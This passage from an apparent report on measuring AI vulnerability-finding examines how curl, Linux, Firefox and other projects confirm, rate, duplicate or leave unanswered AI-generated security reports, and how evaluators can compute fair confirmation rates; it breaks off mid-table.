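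A heavy volume of reports can change what maintainers accept as a vulnerability, as well as how long they take to respond. After a flood of reports from many sources, curl raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, and Stenberg intends to refuse more of the low-severity reports that don't involve harm to users. A finding that curl would have confirmed as a vulnerability in spring might therefore count as an ordinary bug in November. Evaluators should record how many reports they sent, when they sent them, and whether they sent the most convincing ones first. If they did send those first, the early confirmation rate won't hold for the later reports.

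### What happened when curl stopped paying

Paying for reports changes who sends them and how many arrive, but it doesn't affect whether a particular finding is correct. A project that pays from its own budget might also have a reason to reject borderline reports, though curl's rewards were paid by an outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty.

curl's bounty, which began in 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In 2025 the share of reports that curl confirmed fell from over 15 per cent to under 5 per cent. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg blamed AI-written junk, careless reporters and people more eager to find fault than to help. curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive for made-up reports. It simultaneously moved its intake from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub's private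 reporting form.

The number of reports fell sharply. In just under a month on GitHub, curl received eight and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 27 February 2026. But GitHub's form lacked features that curl wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so the project returned to HackerOne without restoring the bounty. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) couldn't tell whether ending the payments or changing platforms had caused the drop. New reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, as though people had been waiting for it. Stenberg wrote in his weekly report that by 11 April they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate and their quality was high. Help Net Security adds that the confirmation rate had passed its 2024 level.

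The timing doesn't show that ending the bounty drove away curl's bad reports and left the good ones, because curl changed platforms at the same moment and AI tools improved at about the same time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), said that all open-source projects had begun to receive good AI-made reports, and ending a bounty can't explain the change at all of them. He didn't know what had caused it, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026). Asked what curl had done to improve its reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

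Bounties alone don't explain the earlier surge in reports to curl, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them and their report volumes stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Dropping the bounty may still have helped, but the eight reports from February are too few to tell. One more confirmation would have doubled that month's confirmation rate from 12.5 to 25 per cent.

curl has changed its intake twice more since then. It took no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Since 26 October it has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports as public issues. Two AI systems tested on curl in different months may therefore have faced different rules, and comparing their confirmation rates could say more about curl than about the systems.

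### Choosing the projects

Anthropic chose Firefox partly because it is complex and among the most thoroughly tested open-source projects, so new flaws should be harder to find. A confirmed flaw in Firefox is better evidence of skill than one in a program that nobody has examined for years. But a hard project may also yield fewer confirmations, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker system.

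Other features of a project make it easier for maintainers to agree with a report. Maintainers who enrol in a scanning programme want the reports, and a large team can work through them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to secure Firefox, which few projects could match. Mozilla also generally doesn't ask for an exploit, and rates a bug as high severity if it shows predictable signs of memory corruption, because it assumes a determined attacker could exploit any such bug. A project that wants to see a realistic attack might call the same kind of crash an ordinary bug.

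An operator could raise its confirmation rate just by picking projects with large teams and broad definitions of a vulnerability. Committing to a list of projects before the first scan, and reporting the results for all of them, prevents the operator from dropping unfavourable ones later.

### Duplicates

A correct finding may not be confirmed if someone else reported it first. Stanley (2026), who handles vulnerability reports for the cloud platform OpenStack, raised this problem on oss-security in late April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He was tempted to assume that anyone else with a language model could easily find the same flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat replied that several independent groups using such models had reported the same flaws to his team during the embargo.

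As the discussion continued through May, Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. He thought the invalid reports were "all invalid in their own ways". If Bagnall is right, two independent reports of the same flaw are some evidence that it is real, though people using the same model could repeat its mistake. A participant posting as ROI AI (2026), from a sales address, thought people were exaggerating the problem. ROI AI had sent OpenStack a dozen reports, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. This is weak evidence, because OpenStack may not have answered yet.

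The Node.js triager receives 20 to 40 reports a week and writes that "we usually receive 3-5 duplicates". If that is a weekly figure, 7 to 25 per cent of the reports are duplicates. If it means three to five for each flaw, most of the reports are duplicates. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list have increased over two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, many of them duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware.

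Reviewing findings before sending them makes duplicates more likely, because it gives others more time to report the same vulnerabilities. A careful operator could therefore end up with a lower confirmation rate than a hasty one using the same model. If the aim is to measure what the AI system can find, the order in which reports arrived shouldn't matter.

| What the report duplicates | How to score it |
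|---|---|
| A private report that the project has judged | Give it the earlier report's verdict |
| A private report still awaiting a verdict | Leave it unresolved |
| A public issue, fix or advisory that the system could have read | Exclude it |
| Another finding by the same system | Count the flaw once |

Suppose maintainers confirm 40 of 100 reports, reject 45, and close 15 as duplicates of vulnerabilities they had already confirmed from private reports. The system found a real vulnerability in 55 per cent of its reports. Only 40 of the vulnerabilities were new to the projects, so a claim about how much the work added to their security should use 40 per cent.

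An outsider usually can't see the earlier private report, so the evaluator has to ask the maintainers when it arrived and what they decided. curl's new public issues make this easier to check, but an AI system with web access can read them too. The evaluator should block that access, or exclude any flaw that was public before the scan.

In Anthropic's public ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If a finding repeats an issue that was already known, the ledger may list it as withdrawn instead, so the number of duplicates doesn't show how often someone else had reported a flaw first.

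### Committing to a claim in advance

After a maintainer rejects a finding, an operator might be tempted to soften the original claim. Anthropic's ledger makes this detectable with a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Anthropic's procedure works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes the finding into a structured file. This includes the project, the version and location of the code, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. Details that Anthropic doesn't know or chooses not to commit stay blank.
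2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public formula that produces a string of fixed length. The file contains a separate hash of the reproducer, not the reproducer itself.
3. It lists the string in the ledger. If it hasn't yet notified the maintainers, the ledger shows only the string and a commitment date.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the same formula on it and check that the result matches the string in the ledger.

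Changing "high" to "medium" in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to write a second file with the same string. A match therefore shows that the file is the one Anthropic committed to. If Anthropic had rated the file server crash as high severity and the maintainers called it an ordinary bug, it couldn't pass off an altered file as the original. It could withdraw the entry and commit to a corrected version, but the old string would stay in the ledger.

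A matching hash doesn't prove when Anthropic made the claim. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or listed the hash. To show that the claim came before the maintainers' verdict, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved before that verdict. The committed file may also differ from what Claude first wrote. If the file contains a firm's severity rating, Anthropic made the commitment after the firm had assessed the finding.

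A hash doesn't show that a claim is correct, that the AI system worked without human help, or that Anthropic committed to all of its findings. A false report produces a valid hash just as a true one does. An operator could also commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's promise never to remove a hash matters because it lets readers count the entries that Anthropic withdrew or hasn't revealed. VulnCheck found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed findings, and therefore questioned Anthropic's accuracy figures. That comparison is a reason to look closer, but it isn't an error rate, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and commits to them again.

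## How projects separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs

curl's maintainers explain why they reject a vulnerability report, and they publish every report once they have dealt with it, including the invalid ones. Outsiders can therefore study how a busy project decides what is a vulnerability and what is "just a bug". This decision can affect an AI system's score more than whether its findings are correct. In November 2026 curl's verdicts on 45 AI findings gave a success rate of 11 per cent if only vulnerabilities counted, and 91 per cent if ordinary bugs counted too.

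### What curl excludes

curl publishes a list of problems that it generally won't treat as vulnerabilities. The list includes small memory leaks, transfers that never end and flaws in test code. If a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse, the maintainers will probably call that an ordinary bug too. They reason that such a server can already cause trouble by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data, and that applications should be able to cope with a crash. They also tend to reject flaws that appear only when an application uses curl's programming library in a way that the documentation doesn't support.

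A bug can be a vulnerability even if it doesn't crash the program. Websites store small pieces of data, called cookies, in the program a visitor uses. A site at example.co.uk must not set a cookie for all of co.uk, because unrelated sites share that ending. But if the address ended in an extra dot, curl accepted such a cookie and could later send it to other hosts. One site could therefore interfere with another, and the curl project confirmed the flaw as CVE-2026-8924.

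The age of the code also matters. curl promises security only for its releases, so it treats a serious flaw in unreleased code as an ordinary bug. An AI system can therefore lose credit for a correct finding if it follows Stenberg's advice to look for flaws in the latest version, often in the development code itself. curl also closes low- and medium-severity reports that affect only releases more than three years old.

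curl's maintainers rate the vulnerabilities they confirm as low, medium, high or critical. A low-severity vulnerability is hard to exploit or unlikely to occur, for example because it requires rarely used options. Internally, they also talk about issues "lower than LOW", whose risk is so small that they think a CVE would do more harm than good. Stenberg says curl has around thirty billion installations, so every CVE creates work for security teams worldwide. That is a sensible reason not to issue one, but the flaw is still real, so an evaluator who scores such a finding as false has misread the maintainers' verdict.

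### Three AI reviews of curl

curl assessed three sets of AI-assisted findings in 2026.

| Findings | Total | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits review, June | 22 | 1 | Not given | Not given |
| OSS Scanner batch, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent hours on them and agreed with one, at low severity. The team called another an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the reported shortcomings.

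In that report, "confirmed" meant only that the AI system had rechecked each finding against the source code. It is reasonable to count all three rejected findings against the system, because the answers were in public documentation. If the maintainers had rejected them under an unwritten rule, the operator could fairly have complained.

The scan also found about twenty bugs that it didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. In this small sample, the system was good at finding mistakes in code but poor at judging whether they posed a security risk.

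In June an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues of varying severity. One became a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026) in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The confirmation rate is 4.5 per cent, against 20 per cent for the Mythos scan, but this doesn't make the engineer's list worse, because a list that openly includes ordinary bugs will have a low rate even if every item on it is right. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 22 the engineer had claimed were vulnerabilities.

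Reports that expose unclear documentation are hard to score. The code works as intended, so the bug report is mistaken, but the documentation could still mislead application programmers. Stenberg saw several such reports in April too. They are best counted separately, because counting them as bugs or false positives can shift the result up or down.

The November batch is the clearest test of the three, because Anthropic's OSS Scanner labelled all 45 findings as vulnerabilities. It rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. curl reduced the medium one to low and agreed with four others. Of the other 40 findings, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the correct behaviour backwards.

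Two success rates follow from the same verdicts:

- **Was there a real problem?** Yes in 5 + 36 = 41 of 45 cases, or 91 per cent.
- **Was there a vulnerability?** Yes in 5 of 45 cases, or 11 per cent.

Anthropic announced 45 security vulnerabilities in its email, so 11 per cent is the right score for that claim. The higher figure would support a claim that the scanner finds real defects, and it should be compared with the 94.2 per cent from Anthropic's outside firms, which measures the same thing.

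Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The scanner had listed 23 ordinary bugs separately, which curl had not yet analysed. The maintainers reclassified 36 of its 45 reported vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. These verdicts are initial, and curl will reconsider any of them if given a convincing argument. They supersede the press count of the first 34 reports, which apparently came from the same batch.

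### A severe flaw from the same scanner

The low rate in November is a poor guide to what the scanner can find. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl in a long time. The security team confirmed it within hours as CVE-2026-92392 and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. In May, Stenberg had written that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities in curl any more, though he didn't rule out another.

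The flaw is in curl's support for HTTP/2, which lets a program run several transfers over one connection. An attack would go roughly like this:

1. The victim starts uploading data to a malicious server, which pauses the upload and then cancels it.
2. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it. The application then frees that memory.
3. While shutting down, curl sends a request that reveals some of its memory addresses to the server. The attacker needs these because modern operating systems randomise where programs keep their data.
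4. curl sets aside memory for the server's reply, and this can land where the old transfer's details used to be.
5. curl follows its outdated pointer, mistakes the server's data for its own and runs code that the attacker has chosen.

Programmers call this a use-after-free. To exploit it, the attacker needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular arrangement of memory, and has only about 23 bytes for the payload. Stenberg thinks most attempts would merely crash the program, so the maintainers rated the flaw high rather than critical. Because curl usually treats a crash alone as an ordinary bug, it was important that the report explained how a server could do more than crash the program.

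curl didn't enrol in the scanning service until late October, so this finding wasn't among the 45. If an evaluator added it anyway, the confirmation rate would rise from 11 to 13 per cent. A plain rate gives curl's worst flaw in about three years the same weight as a low-severity flaw that few users could ever encounter. High and critical findings are rare enough to list one by one beside the rate, with an account of what an attacker could do.

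### How curl's standard has moved

Stenberg (2025) recalls in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* that twenty years ago curl received few vulnerability reports, and its maintainers quietly fixed many smaller problems as ordinary bugs. As people became more aware of security, they reported many more of these problems. But the project has now begun to reclassify some minor vulnerabilities as bugs.

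Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives the results of the first 477 reports to curl's bug bounty, which the project has since ended. These results are a useful baseline for 2026.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Real problems of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 477 under the bounty | 15.4% | 19.4% | About 35% |
| All of 2025, by the end of the year | Under 5% | Not given | Not given |
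| 2026, before the November batch | About 15–16% | About 43% | About 58–59% |
| OSS Scanner batch, November 2026 | 11.1% | 80.0% | 91.1% |

The sum in the 2026 row is approximate because it combines figures from different dates. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmation rate at or above its 2024 level, and he gave the 43 per cent figure in November. Even so, the sum is far above the bounty's 35 per cent. A much larger share of reports described something that needed fixing in 2026 than before the flood of AI-written junk, but counting only confirmed vulnerabilities would miss most of this improvement.

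The number of confirmed vulnerabilities can also grow when the confirmation rate doesn't. By late May, curl was receiving reports four to five times as fast as in 2024, so at the same confirmation rate it would have been confirming four to five times as many vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, it had confirmed 81 in 2026 by November. It had published only 188 CVEs in its entire history up to early May.

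This workload is one reason curl's maintainers are gradually raising the bar for low severity. They now more often give "ridiculous or unlikely" issues no severity at all. Stenberg complains about AI systems that try strange combinations of options until something unexpected happens. Sometimes no real application would use the combination. In other cases the combination fails every time, so a programmer would notice the problem before releasing anything. But he can't dismiss every low-severity vulnerability, because reporters can appeal to the CVE Program.

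The stricter standard makes practical sense for curl. But the maintainers haven't published how many of the November findings would have met the earlier one, so nobody can adjust the 11 per cent to compare it with rates from the spring.

Verdicts can change within hours. On Friday 17 April, curl had six vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* that he confirmed a seventh that afternoon, then changed his mind and called it just a bug. An evaluator who saved the first answer would have counted a vulnerability that curl no longer recognised. Waiting for the published advisory would avoid this, but it can take several weeks because curl publishes advisories together with releases.

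curl's switch to public issues for minor flaws creates another trap. If someone still reports such a flaw on HackerOne, curl asks them to file it again on GitHub and closes the original as "informative", which looks like a rejection. The policy states that a request to refile doesn't mean that curl has accepted the report, and it doesn't mean that curl has rejected it either. The actual verdict will appear on GitHub.

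The maintainers there label a suspected vulnerability "vuln:ASSESS" until they decide, then change the label to "vuln:LOW", "vuln:MEDIUM" or "vuln:NONE". "vuln:NONE" covers any report below low severity, whether it describes a real bug or a complete misunderstanding. The labels give only the 11 per cent success rate from November, so an evaluator who wants both of that month's rates has to read the discussions.

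### Comparing AI systems over time

Suppose two AI systems produce identical lists of 45 findings, and their operators send one list to curl in spring and the other in November. In November, curl confirms five. If the more lenient spring standard let through another five as low-severity vulnerabilities, the first system would score 10 out of 45, or 22 per cent, and the second 11 per cent, even though their findings were the same.

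Both systems would still score 41 out of 45 on finding real problems, because changing the bar for low severity only moves findings between "vulnerability" and "ordinary bug". The share of real problems is therefore a better measure for comparisons over time. It isn't completely stable, since maintainers can still change their minds about what the software is supposed to do. It also doesn't measure whether a newer system has learned to recognise danger.

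The code being scanned also changes. Before the Mythos scan, curl's maintainers had used other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Over eight to ten months, those tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos led to far fewer fixes, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was significantly better than the earlier tools. But he acknowledged that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. The lower number of fixes doesn't show that Mythos was weaker, because it searched code that the other tools had already helped to clean up.

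An evaluator can avoid both problems by running the systems on the same version of the code and sending maintainers the findings mixed together, during the same weeks, without saying which system found which flaw. If one system's results are already old, the evaluator can search curl's published reports for low-severity vulnerabilities that the project's current rules would exclude. This would at least indicate how much the change in rules matters. The evaluator would still be guessing at the maintainers' judgment, but it would be unreasonable to ask an overloaded team to judge hundreds of old reports again.

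### Other projects, other rules

The Linux kernel project has a team that assigns CVE numbers separately from its normal process for security reports. The team reviews fixes as they enter the kernel's stable releases and assigns a number to any that might concern security. The team reasons that the kernel sits so deep in the system that almost any bug might be exploitable, and that often nobody recognises this when the bug is fixed. The kernel documentation calls the team "overly cautious" and gives this caution as the reason for its large number of CVEs.

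Kernel developer Josh Poimboeuf objected to this argument in February 2024, while the policy was still a draft. He pointed out that any change to the kernel could contain an undiscovered catastrophic mistake, so by the same logic the team might as well open a CVE for every change. He was exaggerating, since the team assigns CVEs only to fixes, but he was right that a bare possibility of exploitation is a very low bar.

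A generous policy on assigning CVEs may be better for people who keep Linux machines safe than one that misses dangerous bugs. But it makes a kernel CVE weak confirmation for an evaluator, even though the project assigned it to its own code. The CVE shows that developers fixed a bug and that the kernel team thought it might matter for security. Anthropic's public list includes two Linux CVEs for flaws it describes as letting a user gain higher privileges. If that is true, both flaws are serious, but the evidence has to come from the technical analysis or a working exploit, because the kernel team could have assigned a CVE to a far less dangerous bug.

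For Firefox, by contrast, CVE counts understate how many security bugs AI helped find. Mozilla said Claude Mythos Preview had helped it find and fix 271 security bugs in version 150. Its advisory covered just over 40 CVEs and credited only three of them to Claude, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026). An evaluator who counted only credited CVEs would record about 1 per cent of the bugs that Mozilla attributed to the model.

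The gap between the bug and CVE counts is more likely to come from Mozilla's advisories often grouping many memory-safety bugs under one CVE number than from low severity, which SecurityWeek suggested as one likely reason. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. To count AI-found vulnerabilities in Firefox, an evaluator should use Mozilla's ratings of the individual bugs.

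Mozilla and curl also define "high" severity differently. Mozilla generally doesn't require a demonstrated attack for that rating. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Axios that attackers would have had to combine the flaws Claude found earlier in the year with other vulnerabilities. curl's definition of medium severity covers problems that usually need something else to happen before they become serious.

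Firefox and curl could both have good reasons to classify similar memory errors differently. Suppose an error occurs only after a sequence of operations that no ordinary user would perform. In Firefox, an attacker may be able to write a web page that performs that sequence. In curl's library, the programmer of the application chooses the sequence, and an attacker usually can't change it.

| Project | Usual test for a vulnerability | What a CVE shows |
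|---|---|---|
| curl | Maintainers think the flaw could realistically harm users of a release | The project confirmed that particular flaw |
| Linux kernel | The CVE team identifies a fix that might concern security | A fix exists and may matter |
| Firefox | The bug shows signs that an attacker could exploit it, with or without a demonstration | One or more security bugs existed |

If an AI system found ten such memory errors in each project, curl might reject all ten as vulnerabilities, the kernel team might assign ten CVEs, and Mozilla might rate all ten high but publish them under a single CVE. A total of 11 CVEs across the three projects would be almost meaningless. Reporting each project's result beside its rule lets readers see how much of the difference comes from the rules.

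### Disagreement about severity

The same problem affects severity ratings. Garrity examined findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. He concluded that Claude appeared to overestimate severity. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier update that Claude's ratings were too high compared with those of outside reviewers.

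Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November gives a comparison more favourable to Claude. Claude and an outside security firm had both rated 1,868 findings. They chose the same level for 88.0 per cent of them and were no more than one level apart for 97.9 per cent.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
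| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude rated 76.6 per cent of these findings high or critical, and the firms rated 75.5 per cent that way, a difference of about one percentage point. Garrity, by contrast, found a gap of about 40 percentage points between Claude and the maintainers.

The overall agreement is less impressive than it looks because the firms rated 1,222 of the 1,868 findings high. A reviewer who rated every finding high without reading it would have agreed with them 65 per cent of the time. Agreement was also much weaker on the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, where the firms gave the same rating to 170, or 56 per cent. When the two disagreed, Claude's rating was higher in 169 of 225 cases.

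The two comparisons use different findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of Garrity's sample high or critical, but only 76.6 per cent of the firms' sample. Both figures are Claude's own ratings, so the maintainers and the firms can't have caused the gap.

The maintainers' sample also contained only findings with a maintainer's rating, which Anthropic typically takes from a published advisory. It therefore left out findings that a project hadn't answered, and very likely most of those that a project had rejected or had fixed without publishing an advisory. If the rejected findings had been included with a severity of "none", the share that maintainers rated high or critical would have been even lower. The firms' sample didn't require a response from the project.

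Garrity doesn't give the size of his sample. The smallest sample that could produce both of his percentages is 117 findings, of which Claude would have rated 107 high or critical and the maintainers 60. He took the figures from the ledger after its August update, more than two months before the dashboard's count. The 40-point gap is too large to dismiss, but it may not apply to all of Anthropic's findings.

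Anthropic says that maintainers often follow project-specific rules that Claude can't see when it rates a finding, and that the outside firms tend to give lower ratings because they take this context into account. The firms' ratings in the table are lower overall, but only slightly. Perhaps the firms know less about the projects' rules than Anthropic assumes. Claude's rating may also influence them if they see it before choosing their own. To find out, Anthropic could ask the firms and the maintainers to rate the same findings without seeing anyone else's ratings.

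The maintainers' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. curl's team rates a flaw from the project's point of view because it doesn't know how people use the software, and Stenberg accepts that an affected user might rate it differently. Maintainers also use different scales. curl refuses to use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from factors such as how difficult an attack is and what access the attacker needs. Garrity's 51.3 per cent combines the judgments of many projects, and a flaw that one project rates "high" could be rated "medium" by another.

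It would help if Anthropic published the factors behind Claude's ratings. VulnCheck has criticised the ledger for leaving out the CVSS details. With those details, a reader could see whether Claude had misunderstood the code, assumed an unusual configuration or given more weight to the same risk than the maintainers did. Misunderstanding the code is an error by the AI system, but a rating that assumes an unusual configuration may be wrong for most users and correct for a few.

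Some of the missing context, such as curl's severity definitions and exclusions, is public, so an operator could give it to the AI system before it rates anything, then compare the new ratings with those it gave without it. If the new ratings were closer to the maintainers', the system had lacked information that anyone could have looked up. Decisions about what is "lower than LOW" would be harder to predict, since even Stenberg changed his mind about one of his verdicts within an afternoon.

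## Reports that receive no answer

An evaluator should record an unanswered report as unresolved, neither confirmed nor rejected. The maintainers may not have read it, or they may have fixed the flaw without writing back. If a project discards bad reports without replying, its unanswered reports will be worse than average, but if it silently fixes good ones, they may be better. The lack of an answer can therefore be slight evidence for or against a report, but an outsider rarely knows the project's habits well enough to tell which.

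By 2 November 2026, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. If an evaluator counted these as false alarms, Claude's apparent accuracy would fall when maintainers were slow to respond, even if the reports were correct.

### Finding out why nobody answered

Some projects have nobody left to read reports. Typical signs are a repository marked as archived, months without a code change from a maintainer, and ordinary bug reports that also go unanswered. An old release or an empty security page is weaker evidence. In a February 2026 post to a security mailing list, Joe (2026) traced the fixes for flaws that Anthropic had reported. OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, had disclosed no security issue since 2024, and Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, had made no release since September 2025. Both projects nevertheless appeared to have fixed the flaws in their source code,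 so somebody was still maintaining them.

In an overloaded project, reports wait even though the maintainers are active. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes the work each report requires. He checks the claim and judges how much it matters. If the flaw is real, he writes a patch, works out when it entered the code, drafts an advisory, and discusses these steps with the reporter and the rest of the team. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and he was spending almost all his time on them. He asked people to forgive slow answers. Stenberg works on curl full time, so a project that volunteers run in the evenings could fall behind with far fewer reports.

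Maintainers who merge features and answer ordinary issues but not security reports may be overloaded, or they may be taking a planned break from those reports. When curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for July, its public trackers for issues and code changes stayed open, as Stenberg explained in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Several other projects followed curl's example. An evaluator should check whether a project has announced a pause and exclude the paused days from the waiting time. Answers may also be slow after a pause, since Stenberg expected a backlog in August with more duplicates than usual.

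A report can also go unanswered because it was sent to the wrong place. curl refuses vulnerability reports by email because they are hard to track and to publish later. According to *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), somebody still emailed one to Stenberg's private address during the July break, and he ignored it. An operator who emails curl could wait forever, even though the team gave all 45 of Anthropic's November findings a first verdict within days. An operator who hears nothing can compare the address with the project's current instructions, then ask in public whether the report arrived, without describing the flaw. The instructions need checking each time, because curl alone changed its intake several times in 2026.

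An evaluator can detect a fix made without a reply by running the reproducer on the newest code. If it no longer works, the evaluator can look for the change that stopped it and compare that change with the report. The project's public records may not fully explain the change. The Ghostscript change that Joe found refers to a private entry in the bug tracker, so outsiders can read the fix but not the discussion behind it. Anthropic has Claude scan for fixes that come without an advisory, but admits in *Project Glasswing* that it probably misses some (Anthropic, 2026).

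The evaluator should also compare the date of the fix with the date of the report. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic told them. In those cases the reproducer would fail on the newest code, and an evaluator who ignored the dates would wrongly credit the report with the fix.

Finally, the report may be too recent. Anthropic aims to escalate a report after 30 days without a response, which is reasonable for a reply but short for a fix. Even curl, which reached its November verdicts quickly, had not yet dealt with 11 of the 41 real problems when Stenberg wrote about them. An evaluator should choose the waiting period before sending any reports, and list those still within it separately from those past it.

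### Anthropic's figures for May and November

The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had acknowledged (answered in any way) fell by almost 20 percentage points between May and November. The May counts below appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, except the number of projects, which Coopersmith (2026) copied from the dashboard to a security mailing list.

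| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Sent without review by an outside firm | 1,129 (70.7%) | 3,225 (63.4%) |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (90.9%) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Not acknowledged | 145 (9.1%) | 1,452 (28.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |

The number of reports roughly tripled, while the number without a response grew tenfold. Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings before the November count, and it hasn't said how many of those had a response. If it had removed nothing, maintainers would have acknowledged between 58 and 63 per cent of the reports added since May. The share would be 58 per cent if they had since answered all 145 of May's unanswered reports, and 63 per cent if they had answered none. Because of the removals, the real share could lie outside this range.

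The change in routes explains very little of the fall. It would explain the most if maintainers had answered every direct report by May, which would mean they had answered 322 of the 467 firm-reviewed reports, or 69 per cent. Applying those two rates to November's mix of routes gives an overall figure of 88.6 per cent, only 2.3 points lower than in May.

However, the direct reports may have changed, because by November Anthropic no longer sent them only to maintainers who had asked for them. The November count also included at least 399 more projects, and Anthropic may have started with the projects that were easiest to reach.

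Reports too recent to have been answered could also lower the rate, but they are probably not the main cause. In May Anthropic described its programme as still early in the 90-day disclosure window. Most of the reports in that count were therefore fairly new, but maintainers had already answered nine out of ten.

Overload is a more plausible explanation for the silence. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed high- and critical-severity flaws to report. The average number of reports per project then rose from 5.7 to 7.5.

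Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing November's response rate for the original 281 projects alone. If the rate for those projects had also fallen sharply, overload would be the more likely cause. If it had stayed near 91 per cent, the newer projects would account for most of the fall.

Meanwhile the share of reports with a patch doubled. That share could rise without maintainers working faster, because a fix takes longer than a reply and the oldest reports had waited another five months. The dashboard listed 97 patches in May, 421 around its 26 August update, and 629 in November, which works out to about 3.4 new patches a day in the first period and 3.1 in the second. We would expect this steady pace if maintainers were already fixing as much as they could, although changes in how well Anthropic spots quiet fixes could affect the figures.

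At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to patch all 4,458 unpatched reports, but they have rejected some of these reports and will never patch them.

### The lowest and highest possible rates

An evaluator can allow for missing verdicts by calculating two confirmation rates. The lowest treats every unresolved report as wrong, and the highest treats every one as right:

- **Lowest rate** = confirmed reports ÷ all reports
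- **Highest rate** = (all reports − rejected reports) ÷ all reports

Suppose an operator sends 100 reports, and maintainers would confirm 60 and reject 40 if they assessed them all. They actually assess 80 per cent of the reports they would confirm and half of those they would reject, perhaps because the first group has clearer titles. The evaluator sees 48 confirmations, 20 rejections and 32 unresolved reports. The confirmation rate for all 100 reports could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if maintainers would reject every unresolved report, to 80 per cent, if they would confirm every one. The true rate of 60 per cent falls within that range.

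Dropping the unresolved reports would give a rate of 48 out of 68, or 71 per cent. That is too high, because the maintainers were more likely to assess good reports. If they had instead quickly rejected the bad ones, the same calculation would have given too low a rate. The range is less precise than a single number, but it doesn't require a guess about which reports maintainers choose to read.

FuzzingBrain, a team whose AI-assisted fuzzing system came fourth in a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, had reported 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects by February 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. These figures are enough to calculate only the lowest possible confirmation rate, which is 43 ÷ 62, or 69.4 per cent. This is a rate for bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because FuzzingBrain describes the 43 as "acknowledged as real bugs" and its findings include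 memory leaks of a kind that some projects treat as ordinary defects.

The highest rate depends on what happened to the other 19 reports, and FuzzingBrain doesn't say how many of them maintainers rejected.

| If maintainers rejected | Unresolved | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
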